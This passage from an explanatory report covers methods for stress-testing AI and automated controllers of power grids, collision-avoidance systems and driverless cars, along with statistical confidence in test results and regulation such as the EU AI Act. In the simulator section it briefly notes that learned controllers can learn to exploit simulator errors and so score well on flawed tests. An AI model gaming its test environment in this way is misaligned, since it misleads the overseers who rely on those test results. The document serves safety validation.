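Testers can often avoid this by measuring something that changes before any harm begins, such as spare capacity on a grid. In the robotaxi example, the number of waiting cars stays near zero until requests exceed 40 per minute, but the assistants' spare capacity shrinks with every additional request.

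Backups make the problem harder. If a controller has two data links and needs only one, losing either has no effect on its performance. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a test problem with this structure:

m = 3 − min(|x₀|, x₁)

The system fails only if stressor x₁ reaches 3 and stressor x₀ reaches 3 or −3. While x₁ is zero, the margin stays at 3 even if x₀ rises to 10, so an algorithm that changes one stressor at a time sees no change in the margin. Raising both from 1 to 2 lowers the margin from 2 to 1, and a search that changes them together can use that drop to move toward failure. If the two values are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 3.6 random runs in a million end in failure.

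Some faults appear without gradual warning, such as a software error that occurs only when both links are down. To find these, a tester can start the search from the runs of a covering array, which together include every pair of stressors.

### Removing failures until only the dangerous ones remain

Another approach is to start with so many stressors that the system is almost certain to fail, then remove the ones that are not needed. Eppstein and Hines brought this idea to power grids in 2012 with an algorithm called random chemistry. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, applied it to a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers:

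1. Disconnect 80 of them at random and simulate the result. Repeat until a set causes a large blackout, defined as a loss of at least 5% of demand. This rarely takes many tries.
2. Choose 40 of those 80 at random, and try up to 20 such choices until one also causes a large blackout.
3. Continue in the same way with sets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5. If 20 tries in a row fail to cause a blackout, start again with a new set of 80.
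4. Test every pair among the last five, then every group of three, and so on, and stop at the first that causes a large blackout.

The model grid met the N-1 criterion, so every set that the algorithm finds is a dangerous combination of individually harmless failures.

A successful search took about 47 simulations on average. Only 540 of the grid's 4.2 million pairs cause a large blackout, so testing pairs at random would take about 7,800 simulations to find one. Over many searches, the algorithm found all 540 pairs and 38,212 of an estimated 64,000 dangerous groups of three. Checking all 4 billion groups of three would take one computer about 50 years at the simulator's speed.

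The results also suggest where to spend money. Rezaei and colleagues calculated that halving the failure rates of three lines would reduce the risk of large blackouts by a third.

The simulated grid had simple automatic responses and no AI controller. To test an AI controller this way, engineers would have to include it in every simulation, because a set of failures that defeats one controller may be harmless under another. They could also add lost data links or gas shortages to the starting set of stressors. The method works as long as removing a stressor usually makes the emergency easier to handle, which is true of most equipment failures.

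### Opponents that attack during a run

An opponent can attack a controller while it operates. In the Grid2Op contests, the opponents followed fixed rules, such as choosing among heavily loaded lines. The same rules applied to every contestant, which made the ranking fair but meant that the opponents did not search for a particular controller's weaknesses.

In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali trained a controller with two policies, or sets of learned responses. A general policy ran the grid in ordinary conditions, and a critical policy took over when the load on any line passed a threshold. The reward mostly encouraged the controller to leave the grid alone unless lines were close to overloading.

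They tested it on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, with demand raised by 25% and an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at every step. Each run began with one to five lines already out of service. There are 21,699 such combinations, few enough to test them all without a search algorithm.

| Lines lost at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival score with the controller | 95.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
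| Survival score with no controller | 70.2 | 37.5 | 15.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The controller clearly helped, but Peter and Korkali compared it only with having no controller, so the results don't show whether two policies are better than one. Strangely, the controller did slightly worse with one line missing than with five. The starting failures may have had little effect on how hard a run was, since the opponent went on to cut more lines anyway.

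### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem as

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the run ends in failure,

where p(x_t) is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, of the disturbance at step t. They treat this as a reinforcement-learning problem. At each step, the tester's reward is the logarithm of p(x_t), so unlikely disturbances cost more. At the end it gets a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty based on how far the system was from failing. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. In base 10, for example, disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 earn −1 and −2. The total of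 −3 corresponds to a probability of 0.001.

They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The prototypes came as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save a promising moment and return to it directly. Instead, it controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed them to recreate that moment.

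A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet (150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other. Tree search found a failure from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none with the same computing time as tree search.

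Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to a warning. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the pilots received instructions to follow the same climb rate, so the aircraft approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, and the messages between the pairs conflicted. The developers knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

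Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handled and the other did not. In 27,000 simulated paths, they found 28 that ended in a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. Searching the same number of paths for the reverse case, they found 39. This agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the chance of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

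The search could not find a failure that combined a false sensor reading with a sudden turn, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. When the search found no near-collision from a starting position, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

Flight tests could not have replaced this work. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that development flights use a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. The main version of ACAS X then went through a nine-month evaluation on flights across the United States.

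*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the method in a general form, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, a simulated lunar lander and an autopilot that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground.

### Are the failures realistic?

The main objection to adversarial search is that its worst cases may be impossible or extremely unlikely. As Lee and colleagues point out, another car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. A search that finds this collision has not found a fault in your car's software. Designing against such cases can also do harm. If ACAS X warned pilots earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, it would interrupt many safe flights.

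*Likelihood penalties* are one answer. A tester can minimise

m(x) − λ log p(x),

where a larger λ makes the search favour likelier disturbances. Adaptive stress testing uses a similar trade-off. But the result depends on how good the probability model is. Lee and colleagues used one fitted to radar records of American air traffic, and they still considered some of the manoeuvres rarer than it predicted, partly because their simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots more careful. The most likely failure can also be extremely unlikely if the system is good. One near-collision had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This number is useful for ranking failures but is not the chance of a near-collision on a flight.

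*Physical constraints* rule out impossible disturbances, for example by deriving demand and ice from the same simulated storm. Separate limits on each stressor would still allow ice on the lines during a heatwave. Even with good constraints, the search may choose ten possible stressors, all at their maximum in the same hour.

*Sampling many failures* deals with a different weakness. *RADIUM* (2024) argues that searching only for the most severe or most likely failure gives an incomplete picture of how a system performs. The alternative is to draw many failures in proportion to how often they would occur:

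p(x | failure) is proportional to p(x) if x causes a failure, and is 0 otherwise.

Absurd failures then appear rarely in the sample and ordinary ones appear often, provided that p is accurate.

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses a version that gives more weight to severe failures by multiplying p(x) by e raised to the power of the cost of x. The algorithm repeatedly makes small random changes to a disturbance and usually keeps those that increase this product. It converges faster if the simulator can also calculate which direction of change raises the cost most. Grid simulators may not always be able to do this, because the cost jumps when a relay disconnects a line.

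Delecki and colleagues instead train a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into disturbances that cause failures. Like the cross-entropy method, their method works in rounds and trains on the disturbances with the lowest margins. But a neural network can represent several unrelated kinds of failure, which the cross-entropy method's bell curve can't do with its single peak.

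The table shows how the methods did on two of the test problems. The researchers first collected 1,000 failures by random simulation, and coverage is the share of these that resemble at least one failure the method found. For the lunar lander, collecting them took 2 billion runs, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

| Problem | Method | Samples that cause a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
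| Lunar lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | None |
| F-16 autopilot | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 autopilot | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 autopilot | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing caused the most failures on the lander, but nearly all of them were alike, which is expected because the method is designed to find a single likely failure. An engineer who fixed that failure would still know little about the other ways the controller can fail.

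### Do likelihood penalties hide compound emergencies?

If the probability model used in the search treats stressors as independent when one makes the others more likely, it underestimates how often they coincide. In the earlier example, extreme cold, a fuel shortage and a lost data link coincide on one day in a million if they are independent, but on 1,500 days in a million if cold makes the other two more likely.

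Suppose the controller also fails after a software fault that occurs on one day in 100,000. A search that assumes independence would rate the fault as ten times as likely as the compound emergency and report the fault as the most likely failure. In fact, the compound emergency would be 150 times as likely as the fault.

The same bias affects stressors that last. Suppose a model gives a data link a 1% chance of being down in any minute, independently of the minute before. An hour-long outage then has a probability of 0.01⁶⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰, so the search will almost never choose it. Real outages persist once they begin, so an hour-long one may be nearly as common as a short one.

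In tests of a lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues drew a separate random error for its readings at each of 200 steps, and fewer than one run in a million failed. In the failed runs, the errors amounted to roughly constant offsets in the lander's measured position and orientation, which made it drift off course. Independent errors rarely stay in the same direction for that long, but a single badly calibrated sensor would produce the same effect on every landing.

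In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) measured how much correlated failures add to the risk of blackouts on power grids. They took the dangerous combinations that random chemistry had found and recalculated their probabilities with a Gaussian copula, so that nearby lines were more likely to fail together. Although the correlation was at most 0.15 and faded with distance, the risk of a large blackout on the Polish grid rose to 5.8 times the figure for independent failures. The share of the risk from groups of three rose from less than 1% to about 9%, and on a larger artificial grid modelled on the western United States, it rose from 3–5% to 16–24%. A planner who assumes independence might reasonably check only pairs, and would miss much of the danger from a storm. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so the true effect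 could be larger.

The probability model causes this problem, and testers can fix it without giving up the penalty. They can let the search choose the temperature, then use conditional probabilities for the fuel shortage and the lost link, so that the penalty reflects the correct figure of 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing allows this because the probability of each disturbance can depend on the current state of the simulation, even though Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. If that state includes the temperature and whether the link is already down, a long outage on a cold day is no longer heavily penalised.

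### Recent comparisons of search methods

On standard test problems, the choice of method seems to make little difference to whether a search succeeds. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared its own tool with those in the 2024 edition of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, and found nearly equal success rates. The tools therefore differ mainly in how many simulations they need. The 2025 edition included eight tools, one of which sampled at random. Another used Bayesian optimisation to look for a violation of any of several requirements at once. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a language model as the search algorithm.

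The differences are much larger when failures are rare and varied. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulated a self-driving car at a crossroads with errors in its readings of another car. It compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method for each road the other car might come from.

| Other car's road | Failures under random simulation | Cross-entropy: failure rate and coverage | Diffusion model: failure rate and coverage |
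|---|---|---|---|
| South (same road) | 1 in 690,000 | 0%, none | 21%, 80% |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.7%, 24% | 0.9%, 43% |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.4%, 38% | 1.6%, 78% |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 1.3%, 48% | 0.5%, 90% |

Cross-entropy found no failures in the rarest case, where they were widely scattered. A tester using only that method might have concluded that the car was safe there. In the northern case, it produced failures more efficiently than the diffusion model, but they covered only about half of the known ones. The diffusion model took between 16 and 90 hours to train, depending on the road, compared with about 32 hours for cross-entropy. The diffusion model also missed more than half of the failures in the western case, so running two different methods is safer than relying on either one alone. The search controlled only sensor error, so the comparison does not show which method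 would do best with a mixture of weather, equipment faults and lost data.

### Does retraining on found failures help?

Fixing one failure may leave similar ones untouched. On the invented grid, the search found a shortage when 6 GW of generation is lost and demand rises by 5 GW. Adding 2 GW of spare capacity prevents that shortage with 1 GW left over, but the grid still fails when it loses 7 GW and demand rises by 6 GW. A retrained AI controller may develop new weaknesses, which makes the old list of failures out of date.

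Dawson and Fan therefore alternate between the two tasks. In each round, their algorithm looks for designs that cope with the current failures, then looks for new failures of the best design. They tried this on two model grids, the larger of which had 57 nodes and 80 lines. The design consisted mainly of settings for generators and demand, and the disturbances were line failures. They then tested the final designs on 100,000 random cases.

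Dawson and Fan compared the results with two simpler methods. One improved the design against random cases, and the other followed the steepest path to a failure and repaired it. Judged by their own lists of failures, both methods appeared to have fixed everything by the end, but the random cases revealed many serious failures that they had missed. So a search that no longer finds failures after retraining is weak evidence of safety, especially if the same search supplied the training cases. Dawson and Fan's own design cost more to run in good conditions but had far fewer very bad outcomes, which is evidence that repairs can carry over to failures that were not on the list.

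There is less evidence for learned controllers. Dawson and Fan also repaired a neural network that controlled a robot arm, and in a demonstration on real hardware the arm stopped knocking over a bottle it had to push aside. Controllers that had trained against an opponent coped better with line attacks on Grid2Op, but they had trained for that kind of attack. Training on the failures that a search finds can also worsen performance in ordinary conditions. In some of Dawson and Fan's experiments, training on random cases gave better average performance, and they suggest mixing random cases with those failures.

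To find out whether retraining protects against new compound emergencies, a tester would have to leave some kinds of combination out of the training. For instance, the controller could train on cold spells with line failures and then face cold spells with lost data links, chosen by a different search algorithm. Dawson and Fan's grid test was easier because its 100,000 random cases came from the same distribution that their search had used, where each line had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. On the larger grid, an average of four lines failed at once, but at random locations, whereas an ice storm would bring down neighbouring lines together.

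## How far a test result can be trusted

A search algorithm can show that a controller fails, but not how often, because it is designed to pick dangerous scenarios. If 40 of its 1,000 runs end in failure, that does not mean the failure probability is 4%. To estimate that probability, a tester has to draw scenarios from a stated distribution and count the failures. The estimate can still be wrong if there are too few runs or if the distribution or simulator is inaccurate.

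### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a dangerous combination comes up in one run in 10,000. A suite of 1,000 random runs misses it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A suite of 10,000 runs still misses it about 37% of the time.

A controller that passes every run may therefore still have a serious weakness. If its failure probability is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

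e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3/n.

If a controller has no failures in n runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3% per run. If each run simulates a week of operation, a controller at that limit would still fail about once every six years. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean runs. One failure in the n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

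Measuring a failure probability takes more runs than setting a limit on it. For a failure probability p and n runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means a million runs if p is 1 in 10,000. To be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10% of the true value takes 3.8 million runs. At ten minutes per run, a million runs would occupy one processor for 19 years, or 1,000 processors for a week.

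This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. If a suite contains 50 variants of each of 20 storms, and whether the controller copes depends mostly on the storm, the 1,000 runs provide little more evidence than 20 independent runs. Twenty independent runs without a failure only put an upper bound of 14% on the failure probability.

The controller also has to stay the same throughout the test. If engineers keep adjusting it until it passes all 1,000 scenarios, they have fitted it to those scenarios, so the 0.3% limit no longer applies and they need to test it on 1,000 new ones.

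### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions common in the test and then correcting for it:

1. Choose a test distribution q in which the dangerous conditions occur more often than in the real distribution p.
2. Draw n scenarios from q and simulate them.
3. Give each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), the scenario's real probability divided by its probability in the test.
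4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by n.

For example, suppose a freeze and a lost data link each occur on 1% of days, independently, and the tester makes each occur in half the runs.

| Conditions | Share of real days | Share of test runs | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 25% | 3.92 |
| Freeze only | 0.99% | 25% | 0.0396 |
| Lost link only | 0.99% | 25% | 0.0396 |
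| Both | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 |

In 1,000 runs, about 250 contain both stressors. If 100 of those fail and every other run passes, the estimate is

100 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.00004,

or 1 in 25,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Random sampling would need about 2.8 million runs to do as well.

The method can go wrong when failures turn up where the tester did not expect them. Suppose that two runs with only a freeze fail as well. Each of them counts 99 times as much as a failure with both stressors, so the estimate becomes

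(100 × 0.0004 + 2 × 0.0396) / 1,000 = 0.00012.

Two extra failures have tripled the estimate, and its standard error is now nearly half as large as the estimate itself. The tester should simulate many more days when a freeze is the only emergency before relying on it.

The 250 runs with neither stressor are an even weaker part of this test. All passed, which shows only that the controller fails on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary days. Since 98% of days are ordinary, the true failure probability could be about a hundred times the estimate. A separate, much larger set of ordinary runs would resolve this uncertainty.

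The perfect test distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing that probability, but an algorithm can approach it in rounds, much as the cross-entropy search does. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the environment as an opponent that learns the distribution. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) lets the odds of each disturbance depend on the current state of the simulation. On a grid, a tester could use this to make a data link more likely to fail when the batteries are low.

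### Subset simulation

Importance sampling works best when the tester has some idea of which conditions are dangerous. Subset simulation needs only the safety margin of each run. It splits one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

Take the invented grid with 10 GW of spare capacity, and suppose that plant losses and extra demand are independent, each normally distributed with a mean of 2 GW and a standard deviation of 1 GW. The margin is 10 GW minus both. A typical search would go like this:

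1. Draw 1,000 disturbances at random and simulate them. The worst 100 have margins below 4.2 GW.
2. Starting from those 100, generate 900 more disturbances with margins below 4.2 GW. The worst 100 of this new batch of 1,000 have margins below 2.7 GW.
3. Repeat the process twice. The threshold falls to 1.6 GW and then to 0.7 GW.
4. Generate a final batch with margins below 0.7 GW. In this batch, 110 of the 1,000 have margins below zero, so the grid runs short.

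Each threshold cuts off the worst tenth of its batch, so the failure probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. This takes 4,600 simulations. The same number of random runs would have a 95% chance of containing no failure at all.

The new disturbances in each batch have to appear in their natural proportions, or the multiplication will give the wrong answer. The algorithm therefore generates them in small random steps. From a plant loss of 3 GW and extra demand of 3.2 GW, for instance, it might propose 3.4 GW and 3.1 GW. The margin would then be 3.5 GW, which is below the first threshold. But the new pair is only 69% as likely as the old one, so the algorithm accepts it with a probability of 69% and otherwise counts the old pair again. It always rejects a step that would take the margin back above the threshold.

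Because each disturbance starts from a previous one, the runs in a batch resemble one another. The standard error of the final estimate would be about 21% if the runs were independent, but it is larger in practice. The method also depends on the margin falling steadily on the way to failure. If the controller has a backup data link, the algorithm's first round may discard every run with one lost link, and the algorithm would then never test what happens when both fail.

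### Faster tests of driverless cars

In the best-known demonstration of accelerated testing, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the vehicle under test. They drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. Their method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic would have.

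Importance sampling is difficult on a long drive because the weights multiply. In the example with the freeze and the lost link, each stressor contributes a factor of 0.02 if it occurs and 1.98 if it doesn't, so the combined weights range from 0.0004 to 3.92. If a tester changed the odds in the same way at 100 moments of a drive, the weights would range from about 10⁻¹⁷⁰ to 10²⁹, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on a few runs. The tester therefore has to change the odds only at the few moments when another car's behaviour could cause a crash.

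*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) explains how dense reinforcement learning finds the critical moments in simulated drives. Training starts from critical situations. The algorithm deletes the uncritical moments from each drive, joins the critical ones together, and passes the signal from a crash back along the shortened sequence. If a drive has 3,000 steps and 20 of them are critical, the signal travels through only those 20.

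Testers usually design the traffic in such tests around a stand-in model of the car, and the test becomes inefficient if the real car has different weaknesses. To address this, the 2024 method in the same paper uses several stand-ins and adjusts the mix as results come in. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning methods can expose failures. It proposes a "risk field" to guide the driving software's learning throughout a drive, because crashes are too rare to teach the software much.

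A grid operator could borrow these methods, but has far fewer records of coinciding stressors than researchers have of drivers changing lanes.

### The same controller with different failure probabilities

A failure probability describes a controller together with the conditions it is likely to meet. In the 1,000 runs of the importance sampling example, the controller failed in 40% of the runs with both a freeze and a lost link, in 0.8% of the runs with only a freeze, and in none of the others.

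Suppose those rates are exactly right, and that freezes and lost links each still occur on 1% of days. The only thing that changes is s, the share of freezing days on which the link is also down:

failure probability = 0.01 × [0.4 × s + 0.008 × (1 − s)]

| Freezing days with a lost link (s) | Failure probability per day | Average time between failures | Failures that involve both stressors |
|---|---|---|---|
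| 1% (independent) | 0.012% | 23 years | 34% |
| 10% | 0.047% | 5.8 years | 85% |
| 30% | 0.126% | 2.2 years | 96% |
| 50% | 0.204% | 16 months | 98% |

Repair priorities also depend on how often the stressors occur together. If the stressors are independent, failures that happen in a freeze alone make up two-thirds of the total, so engineers should fix those first. If the link is down on 30% of freezing days, fixing them would prevent only 4% of failures.

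More runs cannot correct a wrong assumption about dependence, because every run draws from the same wrong distribution. A tester who assumes independence and simulates a million random days will count about 119 failures and report a probability of 1 in 8,400, with a standard error of 9%. Simulating a hundred million days would reduce the standard error to 0.9%, but if the true value of s is 30%, both estimates are too low by a factor of more than ten.

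The table required no new simulations, because a tester who keeps the conditions and result of every run can recalculate the weights for any other distribution. Publishing a range therefore takes little extra work. With no information about s, the failure probability in this example lies between 0.008% and 0.4%, a fiftyfold range. A few years of records showing how often the link fails in cold weather would narrow that range far more than another million runs.

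Testers can also report the failure rate for each combination separately. "The controller fails in 40% of freezes with a lost link" remains true if someone later revises the estimate of how often the two coincide. This figure still depends on how severe the simulated freezes were and how long the link stayed down, so the report should include both.

### What simulators leave out

Everything so far assumes that the simulator gives the right result for each scenario. Simulators simplify the physical system to run quickly, which can hide real failures or produce false ones. These simplifications tend to matter most in emergencies.

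| What the simulator simplifies | How this can hide a failure | How this can invent a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Protection devices | Power plants keep running at a frequency that would make their relays disconnect them | A line disconnects the moment it exceeds its limit, though the real line could carry the overload for several minutes |
| Voltage and frequency | The simulator calculates the settled state after a fault and skips a collapse that takes seconds | The calculation finds no solution for numerical reasons, and the simulator records a blackout |
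| Fuel supply | Every gas plant has as much fuel as it needs | Every gas plant loses its fuel in the cold, even those with oil tanks on site |
| Communications | Readings and commands arrive instantly | One broken link cuts the controller off, though the real system has a backup |
| Human operators | Staff answer every request at once | Staff never intervene, though a real operator would have noticed the problem |

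The problem with frequency is easy to see in numbers. Just after a sudden loss of generation, frequency falls at a rate of about

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost and S is the capacity of the generators still running. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose a 60 Hz grid has 60 GW of generators running with an H of 4 seconds, and loses 3 GW. Frequency falls by 60 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 60) = 0.375 Hz per second. Unless reserves respond, it reaches 59.3 Hz, the level at which relays in Texas start to disconnect customers, in under two seconds. A simulator with five-minute steps, such as Grid2Op, does not calculate any of this. It may show a grid that has comfortably survived the loss.

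Fuel and staff matter over longer periods. A simulator that left them out would have missed the gas shortage in Texas and the overloaded remote assistants in San Francisco.

Simulator errors also limit how small a failure probability anyone can credibly claim. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 the simulator shows a pass when the real system would have failed. The real failure probability is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if the controller passes every simulated test. To establish with 95% confidence that such errors are rarer than that, engineers would have to compare about 3,000 simulated runs with real emergencies and find no false pass, and no grid has had that many emergencies.

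Learned controllers can also adapt to the simulator's mistakes. If simulated batteries deliver full power in a hard freeze, a controller will learn to rely on them and will score well when tested in the same simulator. Testing it in a second simulator, built by different people, would expose some of these errors. Adversarial search, by contrast, will report some failures that are really simulator errors, because it pushes towards extreme conditions, where the simulator is least reliable.

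Comparisons between controllers, such as which one leaves far less demand unserved, are often more reliable than absolute figures. If both run through the same scenarios, many of the simulator's errors will affect them equally. This doesn't hold if only one controller relies on a part that the simulator models incorrectly, such as the batteries.

### Tests with real equipment and people

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI controller that coordinates batteries, solar panels and other devices on a local grid. After computer simulations, the team connected the controller to commercial inverters, which link batteries and solar panels to the grid, while a real-time simulator supplied changing grid conditions. Rachid Darbali-Zamora,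 an engineer on the project, said that simulations don't really capture communication problems. The laboratory tests showed how the controller performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

The team then tried the controller at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, one of them a microgrid with a data centre. They ran it for one whole day and switched it off for another. Voltage there usually runs about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. This is useful evidence that the controller works on real equipment in ordinary conditions, but there was no emergency on either day, so the test provides almost no evidence of how it would handle one. Weather and demand also differ from day to day, so switching the controller on and off at random over several weeks would give a fairer comparison.

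Real equipment also runs in real time, so a thousand three-day emergencies would take more than eight years on one test bench. Engineers therefore have to use faster simulations to choose a few scenarios to run on the hardware, especially ones in which delays or relays could change the outcome.

Engineers can also run the controller in parallel, where it receives live data from the grid and computes its decisions while the existing operators stay in charge. The controller has to deal with real sensor errors and delays, and engineers can count its unnecessary alarms. But the grid never responds to its decisions, just as in a replay of recorded data. If the controller would have emptied a battery at 5 p.m. but the operators kept it full, the controller's decisions at 6 p.m. no longer show how it would have managed the evening. Emergencies are also rare enough that the test will probably miss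 them. If one occurs every five years on average, a year of parallel running has less than a one-in-five chance of including one.

Exercises with staff test how people take over from an AI controller, which is the part of the fallback that simulators represent worst. A drill can measure how long operators need to work out what the controller has done. If an AI controller had been running the Texas grid in February 2021 and had handed over with less than five minutes left before power plants disconnected, operators who needed six minutes would have been too late.

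Practice may matter more as automation spreads. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn that people may stop understanding the power system the AI depends on. They suggest that actions with serious consequences, such as automatic protection of the grid, may need a fallback and conditions for manual control. Drills also have limits, because staff usually know they are in one and because ten successful drills in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

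### TAIGR and other American test programmes

Idaho National Laboratory runs Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), a voluntary programme to test AI systems for grid operation. Its main concerns, according to Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025), are invented but believable outputs, plausible but wrong recommendations, and attacks that manipulate a system's data or design. The programme copies the approach of CyTRICS, an existing scheme in which US national laboratories look for security weaknesses in industrial control equipment.

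TAIGR's findings so far concern the industry more than any particular controller. It began in 2025 with a two-day workshop for utilities, suppliers, regulators and academics. Many suppliers there were eager to sell AI tools but acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks. The laboratory and its partners then started AMARANTH, a project on the safety and resilience of such tools, funded by the US Department of Energy. Huffman gave no test results in August 2025, and the laboratory does not appear to have published any since.

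The programme does have an unusual advantage, because the laboratory owns a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, a voltage utilities use on transmission lines. Engineers could disconnect a line there while delaying the controller's data, and see how real relays respond. They would still have to simulate the fuel supply, because they can't freeze a region's gas wells.

Other government tests focus on the AI model. Mjölnir, a test platform at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lets users upload a model and measures how easily an attacker can manipulate it or extract private data, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Utilities can use the results to compare models. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a system that extended the platform to language models and AI agents in July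 2026. A good score against manipulated data, which is one of many stressors, does not show how a controller would cope with the same attack during a freeze.

Independent tests would help small utilities most. Stewart and colleagues point out that large utilities can try several products on their own test systems, while small ones often buy finished tools and have little power to demand changes. They also say that the American electricity sector has no widespread regulation of AI.

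### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including a requirement for robustness. Under Annex III, these systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, their failure could endanger lives and seriously disrupt society and the economy.

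The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. Developers can achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The systems must perform consistently throughout their lifetime and resist attempts to manipulate their data or outputs. If a system continues to learn in use, developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later learning.

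Article 15 does not mention combinations of stressors. It refers to faults in the environment, so a cautious developer might reasonably test a freeze together with a lost data link, but another could test each separately and argue that this was enough. The article also does not specify a number of test runs or an acceptable failure probability. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

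Technical standards will probably settle much of this. If a system meets the EU's "harmonised" standards, the law presumes that it meets the matching requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this gives developers a reason to adopt them. But most of the standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by the time of the update, on quality management.

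Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the rules. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the requirements for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

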